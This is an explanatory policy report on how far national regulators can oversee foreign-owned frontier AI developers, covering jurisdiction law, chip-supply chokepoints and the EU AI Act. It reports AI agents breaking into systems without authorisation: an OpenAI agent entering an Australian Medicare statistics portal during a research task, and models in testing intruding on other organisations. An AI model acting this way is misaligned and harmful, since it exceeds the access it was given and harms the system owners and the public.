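# Can national regulators oversee frontier AI developers that are owned, hosted and financed abroad?

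## Where a frontier developer is located, and what jurisdiction means

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Most such companies are American or Chinese, but people use their models almost everywhere. A regulator in another country may want to inspect a model, have the developer change it, or stop it from operating. But the developer's owners, engineers, servers and investors are mostly abroad, where the regulator's officials have no power to act.

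In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and this one was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline built from documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the portal's operator, Services Australia, until 10 September. Six days later the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's Australian team to find out more. It then helped schedule a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for five days later.

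Australia was responsible for some of the delay, as the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia had a local team to call, but the people who could explain what the agent had done worked in California.

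### The parts of a developer

A developer has several parts, any of which may lie in a different country, and a regulator can do something different to each.

- The parent company has its legal seat and its directors in one state. That state can fine it, order it to act and, in the extreme, dissolve it.
- The state where research staff live can question them, search their offices and prosecute them. The company can respond by moving the work, and a researcher in a branch office may have no authority to open the model to inspectors.
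- At the training site, a data centre, the local state can demand records from the operator, cut the power or seize the hardware. Timing matters here: a finished model is a set of files that the company can copy to another country, so control over the site is worth most before and during training.
- Serving sites are the data centres where copies of the model answer users' requests. A state can order one on its soil to shut down, and the developer can often route the requests to another country at some cost in speed.
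- Customers are within the power of the state they live in. It can forbid its agencies and firms to buy the service, and it can tell local banks and network operators to cut the developer off. No foreign government has to agree, but the country's own users lose the service.
- Investors are the slowest lever. A state can review a foreigner's purchase of a stake in a domestic company, or restrict what its own funds buy abroad, but a minority shareholder can rarely order a change to a model.

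Stopping the service inside the country is the only one of the regulator's aims that a state can usually achieve alone. To inspect or change a model, the state needs someone who holds the model and who either will cooperate or can be forced to.

The number of these parts that a national regulator can reach varies a great deal. OpenAI is a foreign company that sells into Australia. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google, an American company, bought it in 2014. Mistral, in France, is a domestically owned company that relies on foreign cloud services and capital.

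A developer's home state is the one where it has its legal seat and main management, and whose orders it can least avoid. A host state is one where a foreign-owned developer sells its service or has offices, staff or servers. The United States is OpenAI's home state, and Australia is one of its host states. France is Mistral's home state. DeepMind is harder to classify because its managers work in London but its parent company in California has the final say. Britain is best treated as a host state, though it has far more of DeepMind within its borders than Australia has of OpenAI.

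### Who may make the rules

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a person or an act. It has several parts, and a state can have one without the others. A standard account of these parts is the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The publisher's page, American Law Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, describes the Restatement's coverage as "U.S. views on Jurisdiction". However, William Dodge, one of its drafters, notes in UC Davis School of Law's *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* that the sections on rule-making cite the practice of more than 50 other countries.

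*The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes definitions of three kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is "the authority of a state to make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use power to compel compliance.

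To prescribe, or make law, a state needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. The Restatement lists the usual connections in sections 408 to 413. Under the territorial principle, as reproduced by H2O, an open library of legal casebooks, a state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its territory. Under the effects principle, it may also regulate conduct abroad that has a "substantial effect" within its territory. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The remaining connections are the nationality of the victim, the protection of the state's own security, and a short list of crimes that any state may punish.

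All three countries easily meet this test. France has jurisdiction over Mistral through both territory and nationality. Britain has territorial jurisdiction over DeepMind's offices and the people in them. Australia can regulate a service that people buy and use in Australia, whoever provides it. The Medicare breach is a slightly harder case because section 409 requires a substantial effect, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But Australia probably does not need to show a substantial effect. The agent ran instructions on an Australian agency's server, and if that server was in Australia, the territorial principle would cover the act.

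A territorial link can be too weak to support jurisdiction. Ryngaert criticises the Restatement for treating territory as enough by itself, even when the link is very thin. His example is a payment between foreigners that touches the United States only because an American bank clears the dollars. A comparable link for AI would be a request from a user in one country to a developer in another that passes through a data centre in a third. That link alone would probably not entitle the third country to make rules for the model.

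Several states can hold valid authority over the same model at once, and the law does little to rank their claims. The Restatement (Third), of 1987, required each state to ask whether its rule was reasonable given the interests of the others. The 2018 version no longer treats this as a requirement of international law, because it found that states do not follow it. Ryngaert accepts that finding but argues that broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still require some restraint. This seems right, but it gives a regulator little guidance in a particular case.

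Courts have mostly not required states to defer to foreign regulation or interests. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers that British law already regulated. The European Court of Justice declined to weigh foreign interests in *Wood Pulp* (1988). A host state therefore has no general duty to refrain from regulating a developer that the US federal government or California already regulates.

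### Who may hear the case, and who may compel

The drafters think courts have even more freedom than legislators. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, argue that international law doesn't limit which defendants a court may hear a case against, except through immunities such as the protection of foreign states from suit. French courts accept cases because the plaintiff is French, and American courts accept them because the defendant was handed the papers during a brief visit. Other states think these grounds are excessive, but they refuse to recognise the judgments rather than protest that the court broke international law.

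Their best evidence is a European Union regulation that forbids member states to use such grounds against defendants domiciled in the Union, allows them against everyone else, and requires other member states to enforce the resulting judgments. A French user could therefore, in principle, sue an American developer in Paris merely because she is French. If she won, the judgment could be enforced against the company's assets in Ireland or Germany, though an American court could still refuse to enforce it.

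Unlike the drafters, Ryngaert thinks that international law at least potentially restrains courts, though the scholars he surveys are divided. The dispute matters less to a regulator than it might, because on either view an overreaching judgment is likely to have little effect outside the territory of the courts that will honour it.

The law is stricter about enforcement. Under section 432, as quoted by UC Davis School of Law, "a state may not exercise jurisdiction to enforce in the territory of another state" unless the other state consents. Australian officials therefore may not search an office in San Francisco without US consent, even if Australian law clearly applies to what happened there.

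Where an act of enforcement takes place is still an open question. In *United States v. Microsoft*, American authorities demanded that the company hand over data stored abroad. Dodge notes that none of the foreign governments that filed briefs in the case, including Ireland's, called this enforcement on foreign soil, and he treats this as conclusive. If he is right, a state may order a person within its borders to produce records from anywhere. That would help Britain a good deal, because many of the people who build DeepMind's models work in London, but it would help Australia only as far as OpenAI's local team can access the records.

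### A rule that binds and cannot compel

Suppose a fictional country, Norland, passes a law requiring anyone who offers a large AI model to people in Norland to let the regulator test it or pay a fine of 40 million euros. Corvid, a developer with its seat in another country, has 300,000 subscribers in Norland. They pay by card, and Corvid answers their requests from a data centre in a third country. Corvid has no office, employee or bank account in Norland, and it ignores the regulator's letter.

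The rule binds Corvid because people buy and use its service in Norland, and that genuine connection allows Norland to prescribe rules for the company. A Norland court may hear the case and impose the fine of 40 million euros. But Corvid does not pay, and Norland's officers cannot enter its offices, copy the model or empty its accounts without the consent of the states where those things are. The courts there may also decline to recognise the judgment.

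If Corvid opens a sales office in Norland, with eight employees and 2 million euros in a local account, Norland can seize the money and question the staff, but none of them can open the model to inspectors. Norland also has a stronger option, which it had before the office opened. It can order its own banks to refuse payments to Corvid and its own network operators to block the service. Those orders take effect inside Norland and require nobody's consent.

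Whether Corvid then gives in is a commercial decision, since the law is the same however many subscribers it has. At 20 euros a month, 300,000 subscribers bring in 72 million euros a year, and a company might well accept testing to keep them. With 30,000 subscribers, it would earn 7.2 million and be tempted to leave.

Australia's plans will face the same gap. In November 2026, according to Information Age, its government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. A government review also suggested a new crime for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. Australia has good grounds to prescribe all of this for companies that serve Australians. The independent checks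 look hardest to compel, because they require access to the model itself.

So far Australia has relied on OpenAI to appear voluntarily. Sam Altman, the company's head, declined to attend the October hearing, and Kwon flew in from the United States instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which is useful to the Australian government, but the company can withdraw that support.

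### Where nationality reaches further than territory

Home states have an advantage over host states because the nationality principle lets them regulate their companies abroad. The principle applies to companies that run data centres as well as to developers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, along with their operators. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value. Even when a government pays for a data centre on its own territory, the operator may therefore also be subject to US law.

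The figures are rough because they come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and no operator could be found for 36% of the value. Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, by adding the 54% on American soil to 48% of the remainder. This calculation combines an industry estimate for very large data centres with a sample of announced projects of every size, so it is better evidence that US jurisdiction could extend beyond American soil than of how much capacity it could cover.

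They also warn that a legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give a state control of it, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states involved. For Mistral, this means that a French data centre with an American operator is subject to both the French and American governments, even though Mistral is French-owned.

The table sets the three cases against the main routes of control. Each cell describes the position of the country in the column heading.

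| Route | OpenAI in Australia | Google DeepMind in Britain | Mistral in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Can set conditions on sale and block the service at home; the main lever | Can do the same to Google's products, though research in London does not depend on British sales | Can set conditions, together with the EU, in the company's home market |
| Assets and staff | A local team within reach; the security team is in San Francisco | Researchers, managers and offices within reach; the parent company is not | Management, staff and company records within reach |
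| Cloud | Can give orders only to data centres on Australian soil | Limited, since the laboratory relies on its parent's computing, much of it abroad | Can regulate data centres in France; foreign operators also answer to their own governments |
| Ownership | Little to review unless OpenAI buys or invests in Australia | Can review new deals; Google's purchase is long complete | Can review foreign purchases of stakes in the company |
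| Agreement | Needed for any inspection of the model that Australia cannot compel | Useful with the laboratory, but the parent must also consent | Least needed with the developer; more needed with foreign cloud companies and their home states |

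## How economic integration creates chokepoints, and which states hold them

Australia can close its own market to OpenAI, but it controls almost nothing that the company needs to build a model. Some states are in a stronger position. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading AI developer, but it is home to ASML, the only company whose machines can print the most advanced chips. ASML is a chokepoint because many companies depend on it, few people control it, and its customers cannot quickly replace it.

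A state with authority over a chokepoint can interrupt supply, but it is much less clear whether its regulator can use that power to make a foreign developer test a model or secure it better.

### Hubs, and what a state can do with one

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how ordinary business decisions can give a few states power over the rest. They describe the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. A bank gains most by connecting to the payment service that other banks already use, so the best-connected nodes attract still more connections. Those nodes also have lower costs and learn from more customers, and eventually a few of them become hubs that almost everyone relies on. A rival then has to persuade many users to switch at about the same time, so offering a better service is not enough.

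Companies build hubs to save money, but every hub has managers and equipment somewhere, and the state where they are located can give the hub orders. That state can obtain information about everyone who uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also make the hub cut somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

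A state also needs domestic laws and agencies that allow it to give such orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could compel American internet companies to hand over data, but had no institutions to cut other countries off from the internet. Similarly, European privacy law limits what data European governments can collect. Where several states share control of the hubs, they have to act together.

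Farrell and Newman distinguish weaponized interdependence from the power of a large market, which any state with enough customers has, and from one country's dependence on another for a particular good. They also think a commodity with many sellers is unlikely to develop hubs. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Under that definition, a company such as ASML could hold the advantage itself and use it against governments.

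SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, shows both effects. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a New York competitor. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and a bank could hardly do without it.

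After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly compelled SWIFT to hand over payment records. It could do this alone because SWIFT kept copies in Virginia. But the United States needed Europe's help to cut banks off from the network. In 2012 it and the European Union together pressed SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks, and Iran's banking sector suffered badly.

Farrell and Newman expect networks to become more lopsided, at least in the short to medium term. In an older theory, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described the modern world economy as one of complex interdependence, in which many kinds of actor deal with each other over many issues and force is of limited use. They accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but expected dependence to run in both directions and lopsided positions to even out as others filled the gaps.

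Evidence from AI partly supports both theories. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This fits Farrell and Newman's prediction of growing concentration. But those companies depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so they are exposed too. The two theories may disagree mainly about how long an imbalance lasts. Even a few years would be long enough to matter to a regulator, because developers replace their models much faster than that.

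### Along the supply chain

AI models run on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, using ASML's machines to print the circuits on silicon. The chips are packaged with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that come mainly from South Korea. Cloud companies buy the finished chips, install them in data centres and rent them to developers.

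Replacing any of these suppliers takes a long time, and longer during a shortage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had come to limit new AI computing capacity because manufacturers need years to expand. Epoch AI has estimated how far Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can get without foreign suppliers, which gives a rough measure of how long a determined and well-funded state needs to replace them. The hardware entries in the last column of the table draw on those estimates, while the entries for cloud and models are judgements.

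| Stage | Who is concentrated there | States with authority | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced type | Netherlands; United States through American parts and technology | Chinese machines of this type unlikely before the 2030s |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with other American designers behind it; Huawei in China | United States; China over Huawei | Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
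| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; United States through its rules on foreign-made chips | Years for a new plant; China's SMIC at about half TSMC's transistor density through 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron in the United States | South Korea; United States | Chinese memory two generations behind; Huawei's usable supply a 73rd of Nvidia's in 2026, an 11th in 2028 |
| Cloud and data centres | Five American companies own 71% of AI computing power | United States over the companies; host states over the sites | Years to build new capacity; less to change provider if one has room |
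| Models | A few American and Chinese developers | Home states | Days to months for many uses, if a slightly weaker model will do |

The United States has some authority at every stage, including those where the main company is foreign. It claims the right to require licences for goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or software. This connection to the foreign company is fairly weak by the standards of the previous section, but the claim works in practice because TSMC and ASML need American tools, parts and customers. At the last stage, the US government imposed a licence requirement in June 2026 for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models.

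A common summary of this concentration is that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes this claim, citing CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which relies on Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025. That estimate placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China.

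The figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the underlying dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, though Epoch thought the distribution was broadly representative. The data also went out of date quickly, because the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch has since retired the dataset.

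A newer estimate from Epoch AI, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, puts 72% of AI computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Their combined share is about 82%, so "four-fifths or more" is safer than 90%. The lower figure of 54% that Richardson and colleagues used was for very large data centres, not AI chips.

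These numbers measure where the hardware is, but US authority also reaches American-run data centres abroad. The owner of the hardware is usually not the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. A regulator therefore has to consider at least three parties: the owner of the chips, the state where they are located, and the developer that uses them.

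### The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Four states without a leading AI developer hold stages of the supply chain that the leading developers need. Exports by suppliers in all four have been restricted, but the restrictions have followed American policy on China.

The Netherlands has the clearest monopoly. Since 2019, after American lobbying, its government has withheld the licence ASML would need to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 it began to require licences for the better machines of the previous generation as well. The United States then claimed authority over exports of two slightly older models, and in September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own rules to cover them. ASML now had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington, which gave the Netherlands back control of the procedure but left the policy much the same.

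Japan introduced licensing for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, a few months after the United States tightened its own controls. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because American rules changed, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers only in 2025. South Korea's memory makers have plants and many customers in China, and an American rule of December 2024 set the main limit on their sales of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese buyers.

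These controls have had large effects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, attributes China's inability to make AI chips at scale to the combined US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. But none of the measures set conditions on how developers train, test or release models. They restricted supply to certain destinations and customers, so a Chinese developer could not regain access by accepting a safety inspection.

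These upstream states can also use their chokepoints without American instructions, at least for a while. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan acted for its own reasons against another American ally, South Korea, by tightening its controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Using a chokepoint to regulate an AI developer is harder because the supplier is so far up the supply chain from the developer.

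Suppose Norland, the fictional country from the previous section, is home to the only maker of a lens that chip-printing machines need. Norland still wants to test the model of Corvid, the foreign developer that ignored its letter. The lens maker sells to a machine maker, which sells to a chip factory. The factory prints chips for a designer, which sells them to a cloud company that rents them to Corvid.

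Norland can stop lens exports tomorrow, but the machines already in the factory will keep printing, and Corvid's 100,000 rented chips will keep running, so Corvid may not face a shortage for a year or more. When the shortage comes, it will also affect developers that passed Norland's tests and companies that have nothing to do with AI. To hurt only Corvid, Norland would have to make each of the four companies in between pass on a condition and report where its products go. Corvid's home government could forbid some of them to do so.

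The Netherlands is in roughly this position with respect to OpenAI. Taiwan is closer to the developers in the supply chain, since TSMC makes their chips, but it also relies on the United States for its defence. It would therefore be unlikely to withhold chips from American developers over a testing rule. A general interruption in chip supply would not fall mainly on the United States either. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

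Upstream states may have more leverage over governments than over developers. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep its controls on China effective. In return, the Dutch government could ask for concessions such as prompt reports of AI incidents or access for Dutch testers to American models. This would be ordinary diplomacy, and the US government would still have to get the developer to cooperate.

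### Whether using a chokepoint destroys it

The main objection to using a chokepoint is that doing so gives everyone who might be cut off a reason to replace it. American controls on AI chips have given China such a reason since October 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a congressional committee that China is pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips and data centres to models and applications (Chan, 2026).

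Chinese buyers are moving away from American chips. *The Great Decoupling*, by Park, cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's reaches about 50%. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Software is shifting too. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, released its V4 model with support from both Nvidia and Huawei. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86% of their home market by 2030.

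China has even hesitated to accept chips when the United States offered them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The US Treasury would take a 25% cut, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports, according to reports cited by TIME. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it stopped production to wait for Beijing's permission, and it announced a restart later that month after getting regulatory approval.

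China may have been protecting Huawei, bargaining, or both. Either way, offering chips gives the United States less influence if the Chinese government is reluctant to let its companies depend on them. But China eventually approved purchases, which suggests that it could not yet do without American chips.

Huawei also trails Nvidia in output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will equal the computing power of about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, against 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

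Huawei has relied on foreign parts to reach even this level. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied to it in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

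The market forecasts and Epoch's estimate are compatible because they measure different things. A company can win most of the sales in a market that is short of chips and still produce little computing power by world standards. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the technology consultancy Futurum, is harder to reconcile with Epoch's estimate. It predicts that the controls will stop holding back China's AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and cites Huawei's quarterly chip revenue, which rose almost fourteen-fold in nine quarters. Epoch's estimate seems more reliable because it starts from the supply of parts, and revenue can grow quickly from a low base even while memory is scarce. But Epoch has to guess the size of stockpiles, factory yields and the amount of smuggling, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the rough size of the gap.

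Software also slows the replacement of Western chips in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least a few years. WireScreen, a data company, counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips.

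Chips have got past the controls faster than China has replaced its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. One sign of this trade is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Epoch AI says American rules generally permit such rentals, with some restrictions.

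Chinese developers have also stayed close to the frontier despite having fewer chips. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The gap is wider on some tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The leading American models averaged 28.5, though the evaluators had switched off those models' outer safeguards.

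Hardware is generally slow and costly to replace, so a chokepoint can last for years after a state begins to use it. But a lasting shortage of chips does not by itself change what a developer does with the chips it has. The American controls offered Chinese developers nothing in return for accepting outside tests or improving security, so we cannot learn from them whether the developers would have accepted that bargain.

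### When a chokepoint gives leverage over conduct

To influence how a developer behaves, a state has to make supply depend on that behaviour. This is harder than stopping supply and requires several conditions to hold at once.

- The state must be able to aim at one developer. A cloud company can refuse a named customer, but ASML does not know which developer will eventually use the chips that its machines print.
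- The state must be able to find out whether the developer has complied. A chip seller learns who bought the chips and perhaps where they are. It learns almost nothing about what the model can do, though a cloud provider may see a little more.
- The developer must need a continuing supply, and must believe that compliance will restore it. A company with a large stock can wait, and a company under a permanent ban has nothing to gain by giving way.
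- Replacement must take longer than the dispute. Chip supply passes this test easily, while access to a single model often does not.
- The state's own law must allow it to use the chokepoint for this purpose. Export laws mostly serve security and foreign policy, so a Dutch minister would probably need new legislation to refuse a licence because a model had not passed a safety test.
- No stronger state may be able to cancel the pressure, either by threatening the supplier or by retaliating elsewhere.

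The United States comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. In late 2023 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep working with American partners. G42 needed more chips, could show that it had removed the equipment, and stood to gain by complying. The company changed its conduct, but the change concerned its links with China, not the safety of its models. The United States also does not need chip controls to regulate developers on its own soil.

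The three host and home states from the previous section have much less leverage. Australia controls none of these stages except the data centres on its territory. Britain is home to Arm, whose processor designs appear in many of the world's chips, but a condition on those designs would be as hard to aim at one particular developer as a condition on Norland's lens. France and the Netherlands are both in the European Union, but the Dutch government decides on ASML's licences.

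All three do have customers. A government can close its market to one developer without harming the others, and reopen it as soon as that developer complies. It can also write a law for that purpose. Losing one country's customers usually hurts a developer far less than losing its chips would, but the threat is much easier to target and withdraw.

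## Rules attached to selling a model: the EU AI Act

The European Union uses the size of its market to gain legal power over AI developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises model developers through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, have it taken off the EU market and fine its developer.

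These powers work best on models already on sale. But in the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

### How a foreign company comes under the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (July 2026 text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is one that can perform many kinds of task. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

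OpenAI therefore comes under the Act if it offers its models to people in France, even if it has no office or server there. So does a Chinese developer that offers a free app there. Mistral has the same duties in its home market as its foreign competitors. Jurisdiction to prescribe is easy to establish here because the supply takes place on EU territory.

The July amendment left this part of the law largely unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 12 or 16 months and added two prohibited practices, but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

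Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's requests and cooperates with its investigations. Corvid, the fictional developer, would have needed a representative to sell legally in the EU.

But a representative may be a small firm that does this work for many clients. It holds documents, but not the model or much of the developer's money. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the office a useful warning but leaves it without its local contact.

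### Duties, powers and fines

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases an open-weight model under a free licence is exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

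Systemic risk means, roughly, that a very capable model could do harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development, sale or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

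The Commission's powers over these providers are in four articles.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information needed to check compliance | The developer writes the answers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wants them, and request access to it, including source code | The information already gathered must be insufficient, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
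| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A request to reduce a risk needs a serious concern that an evaluation has substantiated; withdrawal covers only the EU market |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

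An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out the detailed procedure. It covers the technical means a developer must use to give access, the selection of outside experts and the developer's right to see the file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Article 92 comes closest to the inspection that Australia would struggle to compel from OpenAI. The Commission can request access to a model but cannot seize it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it or have the model withdrawn from sale. According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, the Act also allows inspectors to enter premises and interview people, but only when they are investigating certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Inspectors could not use these powers outside the EU.

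An order to withdraw a model from the market is less effective against open-weight models, which many Chinese developers publish. Anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps them, so the order would mostly stop new downloads from official sources and any service the developer runs itself.

The Act caps fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Some reports overstate the fines. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for instance, gives a range of up to 7% of global turnover, but the 7% cap applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as some kinds of manipulation.

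Suppose Corvid has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, of which €2 billion comes from the EU and €72 million from Norland. The largest possible EU fine would be €300 million, or less than two months of its European revenue. Corvid would not leave the EU over that, and it might accept a fine rather than delay an important model. An order to withdraw its models would be a greater threat, because Corvid would lose the whole €2 billion a year.

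Norland could copy the EU's formula and threaten the same €300 million fine. But that is more than four years of Corvid's revenue in Norland, so Corvid would probably leave, and the regulator would have no more leverage over it. A fine based on worldwide turnover is an effective threat only if the developer wants to stay, and Australia would have to consider this when setting its penalties.

### The first requests for information

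The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The office more likely sent them on the earlier date, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests, on safety and security, covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether they let independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

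Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The companies were asked for the summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law. Some may not have been in breach, because companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before August 2025.

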